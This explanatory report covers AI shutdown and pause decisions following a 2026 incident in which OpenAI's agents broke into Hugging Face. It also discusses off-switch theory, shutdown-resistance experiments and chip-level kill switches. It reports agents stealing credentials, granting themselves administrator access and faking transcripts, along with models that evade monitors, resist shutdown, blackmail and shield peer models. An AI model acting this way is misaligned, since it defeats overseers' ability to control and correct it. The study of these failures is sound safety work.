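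If the framework led to the pause, then a published promise made a company accept a delay, as supporters of such policies hope. If the break-in led to it, the pause shows only that a company will slow down after a public embarrassment. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but Seetharaman wrote for Reuters on September 1 that the incident prompted the pause. OpenAI's August 18 post gives no dates for the two-week pause but describes it in the past tense, so it probably began by August 4, before OpenAI announced its finding about Astra. OpenAI may already have suspected what the tests would show, but the timing suggests that the break-in contributed to the pause at least as much as the framework did.

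OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no sum of money or length of delay. It said the new monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the inference it monitors. It also moved staff from other work to security and alignment. Outsiders cannot judge from this information how much revenue or progress OpenAI gave up.

When work resumed, OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the more secure environments first, while other Astra and cyber research waited. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told journalists of an urgent need to prepare for the same kind of development at other companies. A developer that expects rivals to catch up soon has a reason to keep its pauses short.

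OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, twenty-seven days after the August 7 announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that it was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold and described stronger protections against harmful use. A limited set of organisations got it first, which Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described as businesses that could use the time to fix their own vulnerabilities.

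OpenAI therefore did roughly what its framework required. It found a possible Critical capability, slowed down, added safeguards and went ahead after judging for itself that they were good enough. Six days after the release, it amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. This caution is sensible, but it would have been more useful to customers before the launch.

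The pause did not obviously put OpenAI behind its competitors. Semafor reports that the company described GPT-6 Astra as surpassing Anthropic's most advanced models. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds that OpenAI built it with its largest training run so far, using more than 100,000 specialised chips. The big reinforcement-learning run was still on hold eight days before the launch, so it was probably meant for a later model. Delaying that run was easier because OpenAI had a strong product ready to sell.

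### GPT-6.1 Astra

A better test came at the end of September. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

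OpenAI's own tests found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before it had harmed anyone outside the company, and OpenAI gave up a planned product because of the result. It could have quietly reinterpreted the disappointing score instead. Fear of another scandal may well have contributed to the decision, but OpenAI still withheld the model. The August pause is harder to credit to good faith alone, because it followed a break-in that OpenAI had already had to admit.

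Shelving a release keeps a model away from customers, but it doesn't necessarily stop people inside the company from running it. OpenAI had no plans to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a rule against releasing unsafe models would not have prevented that incident.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But according to passages of the system card quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, the model also showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A developer that relies on alignment tests to decide when to stop has to assume that models behave the same way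 outside the tests, and that assumption is getting harder to check.

### Stops at other companies

Developers other than OpenAI have also had incidents. In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company misconfigured the test and left the model able to reach the internet, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). The article also mentions a security incident involving Anthropic's systems and a renewed push in Congress for a kill-switch bill.

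Anthropic did not match OpenAI's pause in training. It told Axios in August that its guardrails prevent the kinds of misaligned behaviour that might require one. By then, both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first, as Anthropic had done with Mythos, one of its most capable models. Anthropic's clearest voluntary stop came on November 30, when it paused the general release of new advanced models. Its withdrawal of two models in June is weaker evidence of good faith, because a government order prompted it.

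Anthropic's voluntary stops and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra were decisions about who may use a finished model. OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer, and the training run it kept on hold, are better evidence that a leading developer will interrupt training. Anthropic says it had less reason to pause, which may be true, but outsiders can check this only if they can see how well its guardrails and monitoring work.

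### What outside reviewers could see

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's invitation. Three researchers spent a total of six days at the company's offices. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data. The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. OpenAI did not pay METR, although it provided free use of its models, worth about $400,000 at list prices.

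That access was unusually deep, and it produced findings that embarrassed OpenAI, including that agents had faked parts of their own transcripts in about 7% of the cases the investigators examined. But the terms excluded most of what would bear on whether OpenAI should have stopped sooner. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary of the report that the scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned remedies, as well as the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The June 27 decision fell within the dates that OpenAI had set, but nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later, and the questions concerned the agents' behaviour. The public has only OpenAI's account of why the staff let the run continue.

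OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the published report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the report. In a footnote, METR admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. It says this worry affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

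In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one commenter praised the investigators' work but denied that the report was independent in any sense, since METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. Others pointed out that the team could not query the model responsible for most of the activity and had to analyse much of the material with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

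The report still has some value. It established facts about the agents that OpenAI might not have volunteered, and METR disclosed the report's limits openly enough for critics to quote them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents before its own report came out. But an investigator who needs a company's invitation is badly placed to press that company on why it failed to stop.

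In October, METR examined Anthropic's reasoning for its claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

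Anthropic also showed METR examples that it had withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a serious problem for Anthropic's explanation of why it did not pause. If the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, there is less reassurance with each more capable model, and a company whose methods might miss a higher risk could unknowingly pass the point where it ought to stop.

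### Willingness and detection

The events at OpenAI support modest trust in a developer's willingness to stop. The company interrupted training for two weeks, kept a larger run on hold for longer and gave up a planned release, all while competitors carried on. A simple reading of the prisoner's dilemma would not predict this. But no developer has yet faced the harder choice of whether to halt for many months while a rival takes the lead. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than a month after announcing that the model might be Critical.

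The evidence on detection is worse. Hugging Face caught the break-in, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only after an alert about a different attack. By then the intrusion had been over for six days. A company can sincerely intend to stop and still fail to, because the people who see the danger may not recognise it or may be unable to tell someone with the authority to act.

A developer's willingness to stop can also affect what it detects. Monitoring takes money and computing power, and before July OpenAI had chosen to devote them to other systems. A developer that would rather not face a decision to stop can look less closely, and may never have to admit, even to itself, that it made a choice. OpenAI afterwards adopted a rule that responders should pause an activity if they cannot quickly rule out a serious alarm. That rule addresses hesitation after an alert, but it doesn't help with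 work that nobody monitors.

The public knows about the advice of June 27 because the agents later attacked a company that caught them and said so. If they had stayed inside OpenAI's network or broken into a business with weaker defences, the advice might never have been published. Reporting rules might not have revealed it either. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the attack. Developers may also have stopped dangerous runs without anyone outside hearing about it, but a company has much more reason to publicise a responsible pause than a warning it ignored. The known cases therefore probably make developers look more willing to stop than they are.

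## Can a company reliably switch off its own system?

After a company decides to stop an AI system, it still has to stop it. In July 2026, OpenAI's responders began ending the agents' runs within hours of the alert, but a version from the same family as the research model behind the break-in ran for ten more days because nobody had found it.

The table lists the main switches available to a willing company. The speeds are typical ones, counted from the moment somebody gives the order.

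| Switch | What it stops | What survives | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a session or run | One conversation or one agent's work | Other sessions; files, messages and payments already sent | Seconds |
| Revoke credentials | The agent's access to an account or service | The model, the agent's program and any other access it has | Seconds if the service checks every request; longer if it honours a pass until the pass expires |
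| Stop inference | Everything the model produces on those servers | The weights; copies on other servers | Minutes on known servers; days if staff must search for copies |
| Pause a training run | Further learning | Saved versions of the model, which people can still run | Minutes, with the loss of work since the last save |
| Cut the network | Contact with the outside world | The computation; anything the agent has left on outside machines | Seconds to minutes |
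| Cut the power | All computation on the affected machines | The weights on disk; copies at other sites | At once, unless backup power takes over |

A developer that owns its servers can use all of these methods. A cloud provider can suspend a customer's account or cut the network or power, but it usually cannot tell which of the customer's programs is dangerous, so it has to stop harmless ones too.

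OpenAI used most of these switches in July, and its technical report shows how much each one left in place. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on July 5, but on July 19 agents from a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had obtained and left in shared storage, and they used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to pass messages. Removing accounts does little against an agent that can make new ones. OpenAI ended up rebuilding the whole compromised cluster.

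The agents had also stored files in an account on another company's service. Cutting off OpenAI's own network could not remove those files, so OpenAI needed a separate process to preserve them as evidence and take them down. OpenAI also could not easily stop all evaluations of one kind at once. It is now developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task, which suggests that in July its staff had to track them down one by one.

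Stopping an AI system abruptly can itself cause damage. Perez compares AI agents with chemical plants, where a sudden halt can release the heat and pressure that the running process was holding in check, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. Similarly, stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave them split between two systems. Many operators also have no good way to stop a system. Perez used two language models to classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and looked at what was missing where a stop had been possible but nobody made one. It was mostly the technical means for physical harms and agentic systems, and the legal authority for informational and economic harms, such as deepfakes and fraud.

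### OpenAI's one-hour procedure

Perez also finds that no leading developer's published safety framework provides for halting a model that is already running. OpenAI went further in August 2026 with a procedure it described outside its framework. The procedure covers reinforcement learning training and evaluations in which a model uses tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers all work with tools.

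When detectors monitoring a model's internal activity flag something, OpenAI's automated investigators examine the agent's actions, its written reasoning and the full sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting the activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff get a page at any hour and have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

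On June 27 the on-call staff did not think they had a reason to stop the evaluation. Under the August rule, they would have needed a reason to let it continue. However, the deadline applies only to the most severe alerts, and a person still has to stop the evaluation. OpenAI was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the paged staff do not respond within a short time. Its eventual aim, according to its August 26 post, is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

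Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, so a test that needs 1,000 chips for inference needs about 200 more for monitoring. If a company monitored half of all its inference, its total inference compute would rise by about 10%. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its inference it monitors and said it would not pass the cost on to customers. A developer under financial pressure could save a good deal of money by monitoring less, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

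### The time budget

The time needed to stop a dangerous agent depends on how quickly monitoring detects a problem, staff receive an alert, they decide whether to stop the agent, and they carry out the stop. OpenAI's procedure sets targets for the alert and the decision that total about an hour.

| Stage | August procedure | July incident |
|---|---|---|
| Agents regain internet access until staff get an alert | No limit until the monitoring picks up the activity, then 30 minutes | About 11 days (July 8 to July 19) |
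| Alert until responders begin to stop runs | 30 minutes | About five and a half hours |
| First stop until the last known copy is off | No stated limit | 10 days |

Nearly all of the eleven-day delay in July came before the alert, so the procedure's 30-minute deadline for staff would not by itself have made OpenAI hundreds of times faster. If OpenAI had adopted only that deadline and kept its old monitoring, it would have saved five hours.

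Agents still read 956 stored secrets in those five hours, or about 170 an hour. Even a response within an hour, which is fast for a company, is slow compared with the agents. At the same pace, they could read about 85 more secrets in the half hour that the new rule gives staff.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the July 11 breach. That could mean within hours of the agents regaining internet access on July 8, or about two days later. Either would meet the one-hour target, because the hour starts only when the monitoring detects something.

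Monitoring may sometimes detect nothing. Axios reports that Anthropic tested the monitor it used for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, by running 40 specially designed simulated attacks past it ten times each. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning also depend on that reasoning being accurate, but Fortune notes that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that it sometimes isn't. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions.

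### What automation gains and what false alarms cost

An automatic shutdown would remove the half-hour delay for human review and the hesitation that let the June evaluation continue. It could also act on hundreds of agents at once. But dangerous runs are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms.

OpenAI's August documents give no false-alarm rate, but even a low rate can mean that most alarms are false when dangerous tasks are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a company runs 100,000 agent tasks a day and ten of them are dangerous. Its monitor catches 90% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flags one harmless task in a thousand. On an average day it raises nine true alarms and about 100 false ones, so more than nine alarms in ten are false. If staff spend half an hour on each false alarm, they lose 50 working hours a day. They may also come to expect false alarms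 and clear the real ones too quickly.

With automatic shutdown, the company would instead lose about 100 harmless tasks a day, or 0.1% of its work. That matters little if each task is a short test that staff can run again, but it is serious if a false alarm interrupts a training run on thousands of chips or an agent in the middle of a customer's payments. It therefore makes sense to start using automatic shutdown on small, repeatable jobs, such as the evaluations that caused the trouble in July. OpenAI seems to be moving in this direction, since it plans tiered responses and reserves automatic shutdown for severe cases.

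A company can reduce false alarms by having slower, more expensive investigators check each case before anyone acts. OpenAI's procedure includes this check, which probably takes up much of the first 30 minutes. Shortening the check means either accepting more false alarms or paying for more computing power.

### Would a system let itself be switched off?

An AI agent that can break into other companies' servers may also be able to interfere with its own shutdown. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued, a system with almost any task is more likely to finish it if it keeps running, so it could resist shutdown without having a survival instinct.

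In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that this argument proves much on its own. He points out that an agent may have several goals, and one of them may be to respect people's wishes. Staying switched on could help with the coffee but conflict with that goal. Whether the agent resists shutdown then depends on all of its goals and how it weighs them.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out what kind of goal would give a system a reason to keep its off switch. In their model, a robot considers an action worth *U* to a human, where *U* is positive if the action would help and negative if it would do harm. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain about *U*. It can act without asking, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let the human decide. The human knows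 *U* and allows the action only if *U* is positive.

Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that *U* is +10 and a 20% chance that it is −20.

| Robot's choice | If *U* = +10 (80%) | If *U* = −20 (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Letting the human decide is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. The robot therefore does better by leaving its off switch alone, even though it estimates that its action is probably good.

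The result holds for any beliefs the robot might have. A human who decides correctly turns *U* into the larger of *U* and 0, and that is never less than *U* and never less than 0. Taking averages gives

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0),

where E stands for the expected value. The left side is the value of letting the human decide, and the right side is the value of the better of the robot's other two choices.

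The advantage disappears if the robot is certain of *U*. If it knows that *U* is +10, acting and asking are both worth 10, so it has no reason to prefer asking.

The advantage also shrinks if the human makes mistakes. Let *e* be the chance that the human decides wrongly, whatever *U* is. Letting the human decide is now worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*.

Asking the human is worth more than 4, the value of going around the switch, only if the human's error rate *e* is below one third. If the human is wrong 40% of the time, asking is worth 3.2, so the robot does better by going around the switch.

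A robot's certainty and human error together weaken its incentive to accept shutdown more than either does alone. A robot that sees a 99% chance of gaining 10 and a 1% chance of losing 20 benefits from asking a human first only if the human is wrong less than about 2% of the time. A robot that is completely sure its action is good loses by asking if there is any chance the human is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let its passenger switch it off. The same reasoning is alarming if a system wrongly believes its operators are as unreliable as the toddler.

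*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a trade-off in making the system less certain, because a robot that is too uncertain about what people want will defer so often that it is of little use to them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the robot's proposal as a message to the human and finds that the human has no incentive to lie in reply. There is still the basic weakness that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too sure of what people want and knows them to be irrational.

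A larger problem is that developers do not build current models like the robot in the game, which cares only about what is good for the human and knows that it might be wrong. OpenAI trained its agents partly by rewarding scores on tasks, and in July many of them were trying to raise a score. The game describes what a developer would have to achieve in training, but nobody can yet inspect a large model and confirm that it has the right kind of uncertainty.

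Other theorists have tried to write obedience into the system's goals. Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that no ordinary scale of rewards can make disobeying a shutdown command always unacceptable, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. A designer would have to rank the command above every other goal. Vincent Conitzer proposes the opposite approach, a system whose main goal is to be switched off. It does useful work only because its containment keeps it from reaching that goal, and if it became capable enough to defeat the containment, it would shut itself down. Perez observes that the plan works only if the developers then stop building anything stronger, so it relies on their good faith.

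### What models do when told to stop

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the best-known experiments on shutdown. According to Thorstad, the researchers had thirteen models request a series of maths problems one at a time. Partway through, a message told the model that its next request would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

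Instructions changed the results considerably. When the user told the models to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted in 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instruction took priority over every other. Perez gives a higher figure from the same research, with some models resisting up to 97% of the time even when explicitly told to allow shutdown. Where the instruction appeared may explain part of the difference. Perez reports that most models resisted more when it was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is worrying because developers normally expect the system prompt to carry more weight.

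The dispute is about why the models carried on. A replication project from a one-week AI safety project sprint, published by BlueDot, describes the two explanations as self-preservation and ambiguous instructions. The models were told to finish the problems but weren't clearly told that the shutdown mattered more. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested the second explanation by telling three leading models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe them out and replace them with something more capable.

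That is good evidence against a survival drive, since a model trying to survive should resist more when it learns that it is about to be erased. Thorstad adds that the original study covered one task, that nothing harmful depended on the outcome, and that most of the stubborn resistance came from Grok 4. All of this weakens the case that current models want to stay on. It is less reassuring for an operator, who may have to send a hurried, badly worded order in an emergency and needs the model to stop even if it misunderstands.

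Rates also depend heavily on the setting. Perez reports that when Anthropic placed models in a fictional company that planned to replace them, leading models blackmailed the responsible executive in 79% to 96% of runs. In a different benchmark, which used realistic and harmless situations, the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16%, among the lowest of the kinds of misbehaviour measured. The fictional company gave the models a strong motive and an easy opportunity, so the high rates show what models can do under pressure but are little help in estimating how often they would do it in an office.

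Models may also protect each other from shutdown. Fortune (2026) describes a study by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, who asked seven models to do a task that would lead to another model's shutdown. All seven acted to keep the other model running, using methods that included deception and disabling the shutdown. This matters for plans for automatic shutdown because companies increasingly use AI models to monitor other AI models.

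The newest and largest test is more encouraging. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of agents working on software tasks, inserted a request to stop at various points, and observed what a model did next. They tested seven models with six kinds of request, such as a direct order, a production emergency or a warning that the budget was running out. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. Across 63,000 tests, models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed to comply in at most 0.3% of cases on every set.

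Without the signature check, compliance was much worse. On one set of tasks, Qwen's failure rate rose to 47.5% and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23%. In most of the additional failures, the agent kept working without refusing or asking for a delay, so a company that watched only for open refusals would have missed them.

However, an agent is sometimes right to ignore an order of unknown origin. Biyani and colleagues also hid false stop requests in files the agents read during their tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored real requests, obeyed 26 of the 32 false ones, while Qwen obeyed none. Perez describes a real agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. An agent that stops for anybody gives attackers an easy way to disable it, so a stop command needs proof of who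 sent it.

Some agents verified that the request to stop was genuine and still kept going, often to finish the task. One model treated a warning about its budget as a reason to work faster.

Even a very low rate of ignoring stop requests matters when there are many agents. About 1,200 agents posted on the message board in July. If each had a 0.3% chance of ignoring a stop request, about four would have carried on. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the break-in, with reduced safeguards, but scored excellently in these later tests. This is possible because the tests measure what a model does after somebody tells it to stop, and nobody told those agents to stop until July 19. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would pass their test perfectly. They also note that an agent's reply that it is stopping does not prove that the process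 has ended.

### Switches outside the system's reach

Instructions and training help. After the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the ExploitGym test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software controls it uses for ChatGPT. But a company cannot count on a model to cooperate when it is misbehaving. Perez concludes that stopping an agent must depend on controls that it "cannot alter, disable, or circumvent".

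The switch needs its own accounts and its own network, and the agent's machines must have no permission to change it. Putting it outside the model isn't enough. OpenAI's monitoring tool was a separate program, but on July 19 agents got credentials for it, and they had administrator access to the cluster where they were running. Anyone with that access can often restart what somebody else has stopped.

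Several switches are safer than one if they fail for unrelated reasons. If two such switches each fail one time in ten, both fail together only one time in a hundred. But when both depend on the same administrator password, an agent that steals it can disable both, so the second switch adds almost no protection. OpenAI has since put one layer of network isolation around each sandbox and a separate one around the cluster, with controls meant to prevent the agents' machines from changing their own network limits. It also uses its own models to attack these barriers to find gaps.

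Vendors make similar promises about commercial products. MuleSoft's switch blocks the credentials an agent needs, and the company says, "The kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it", according to Axios. That is plausible for credentials the product manages, but the switch can't block a password an agent finds elsewhere. OpenAI's agents found 14 working passwords for Hugging Face on the public internet.

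Physical switches are the hardest for software to reach. A technician can disconnect a rack of servers by hand without relying on a password, and a chip that stopped working unless its permission was renewed would provide a similar barrier in hardware. But the technician can only disconnect the right rack if somebody knows where the model is running.

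## How would an off-switch built into AI chips work?

A keep-alive chip would stop working when its permission runs out, so nobody would have to find the right rack to shut it down. Researchers have published several designs, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that by April nobody had manufactured either of the two leading ones or tested them against physical attack.

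### Why an "off" signal is not enough

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) rejects the obvious design, a chip that shuts down when it receives a signal, because no signal can reliably reach chips that are in an unknown place, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. A thief could create these conditions by keeping the chips offline in a metal-lined room in a rented warehouse.

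Knowing where the chips are doesn't solve the problem either, because their owner controls every cable into the building and can filter out a shutdown message. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the only reliable remote off-switch is a time-limited licence that the authority can decline to renew. An owner who blocks messages also blocks the renewal, so the chip stops working when the licence expires.

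### The embedded off-switch, step by step

Petrie's 2025 design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block does a simple job the chip cannot work without, such as sending data left or right depending on the first digit of its address. Without permission, the blocks stop doing their jobs and the chip's calculations go wrong.

Permission comes as a digital signature. In public-key cryptography, an authoriser signs a message with a private key, a secret number that it never shares. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine but cannot use that key to sign anything.

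The process works like this:

1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero.
2. The block generates a random number that it will use only once, which cryptographers call a nonce. The chip sends this number to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is genuine and the number matches, the block raises its allowance by a set amount.
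5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one.
6. At zero, the block stops working until it receives another licence.

The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. It has 128 bits, so there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. If a million chips with 1,000 blocks each used two licences per block every day for five years, they would use about 3.7 trillion licences. The chance that a new number matched any of the old ones would be about one in 10²⁶. The chip also holds no secret for an attacker to extract, because the public key stored on it can't be used to make licences.

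Each block needs fewer than about 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Ansari thinks 40,000 would be barely enough once designers add protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. But even if each block needed five times as many, 10,000 blocks would use only 2.5% of the chip's transistors, so lack of space is unlikely to prevent anyone from building the off-switch.

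Computer security usually favours the attacker, who needs to find only one weakness while the defender has to protect everything. Petrie's design reverses this advantage, because an attacker has to get past thousands of separate blocks without damaging the chip. Designers can place the security circuits right next to the logic they control, so that a slip while cutting a security circuit destroys the logic beside it. The circuits on leading AI chips are also too small for most common circuit-editing tools to edit precisely.

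If an attacker can safely disable a single block 99.9% of the time, the chance of safely disabling all 10,000 blocks on a chip is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about one in 22,000. The attacker's budget is also a constraint. Petrie mainly considers a secret project with around $1 billion, and the goal is to keep it from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. Even if the project already had the chips and spent its whole budget on unlocking 10,000 of them, it could afford only $100,000 per chip, or $10 per block.

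These calculations assume that an attacker has to defeat each block separately. If every block had the same design flaw, one attack might defeat them all. Petrie therefore suggests putting several kinds of block on each chip, including one that uses no cryptography. That block stores 10,000 secret digits, each 0 or 1, and each monthly licence must supply 50 of them. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the digits and would typically have to guess about 25 for the next licence. That would take up to 2²⁵, or about 34 million, attempts, which would last about a year at one per second.

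Thousands of blocks also give a legitimate chip more ways to fail. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of being faulty, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one faulty block. Petrie acknowledges that flaws could stop legitimate work but expects chip makers to manage them as they do in other circuits.

### Licensing through firmware

A simpler version might work on existing chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a form of offline licensing, in which a chip checks its own licence without a live connection to the regulator. The check is in firmware, the low-level code that controls the chip.

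Each licence names one chip and allows it a fixed number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace its work. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip checks the regulator's signature, records the licence's number so that nobody can reuse the licence, and counts down the cycles. When they run out, the chip halts and checks for another licence.

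Petrie estimated that developers could build a rough version in three months and deploy the system within a year, because Nvidia's public documents suggested that the H100 already had the necessary security features. A firmware update could also reach chips that customers already own, whereas a new circuit could only be built into new chips. But the manufacturer would have to write and sign the firmware, and owners would have to install it. Unless a government compelled them, the system would depend on the good faith of both at the start, though much less afterwards.

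Firmware is easier to defeat than thousands of separate circuits. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes an attack in which someone loads altered firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage at the moment it checks the signature. The attack requires physical access and would be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. An owner could also save up licences and keep running the chips after the regulator stopped issuing them. The embedded design largely prevents this, because each licence works only for the number that a block has just generated.

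Chip makers could build offline licensing into new hardware instead, which Petrie expected to take two to four years. Ansari describes a version from the RAND Corporation in which a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), offline licensing could also work at sites without a permanent connection, because somebody could deliver new licences by hand.

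None of these licensing designs monitors what a chip is computing, so a regulator that refused a licence because of one dangerous program would also stop everything else on that chip.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, to control particular kinds of work. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the "guarantee processor", and all data going in or out would pass through this processor. It could count the computation in a training run and block the run at a set limit. It could also require a licence for large runs only, or block further training of a model that failed a safety test.

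If someone broke into the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the chip's secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. The guarantee processor would block the chip unless the owner regularly installed updates, perhaps every three months. The power to change the rules could belong to the chip's owner, a regulator or several governments, which would have to agree on any change. The rules could always permit some approved work, so that a hospital could keep running a model already known to be safe even if a licence lapsed.

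FlexHEGs could not detect what people intended to do with a result. For example, Petrie and colleagues note that searching a computer system for flaws is the same computation whether someone wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. OpenAI's responders had a similar problem with the hacking test in June. A developer could also get around some limits by dividing a large system into smaller models, each of which would appear harmless when checked by its own guarantee processor.

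*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes flexHEGs as still conceptual and recommends developing offline licensing in parallel. Petrie and Aarne also suggest adapting the card that connects a server's chips to the network so that it acts as the guarantee processor. Outside companies might be able to make such cards without waiting for a new AI chip, but an attacker could separate a card from the chip more easily than remove a circuit inside the chip.

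### An outside monitor

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, describes a different design. A trusted monitor outside the AI system sends a 64-byte message, and a small module on the chip responds by disabling or slowing computation. The module detects the message among data travelling to the chip's memory, and it has no software controls that an AI system could use to turn it off. Checking that the message is genuine takes about 1,376 clock cycles, roughly a millionth of a second.

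A hostile owner could block this "off" signal, which is the weakness that led Petrie to choose a keep-alive design. It makes more sense in a data centre whose operator wants the switch to work but worries that an AI system might take over the software, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

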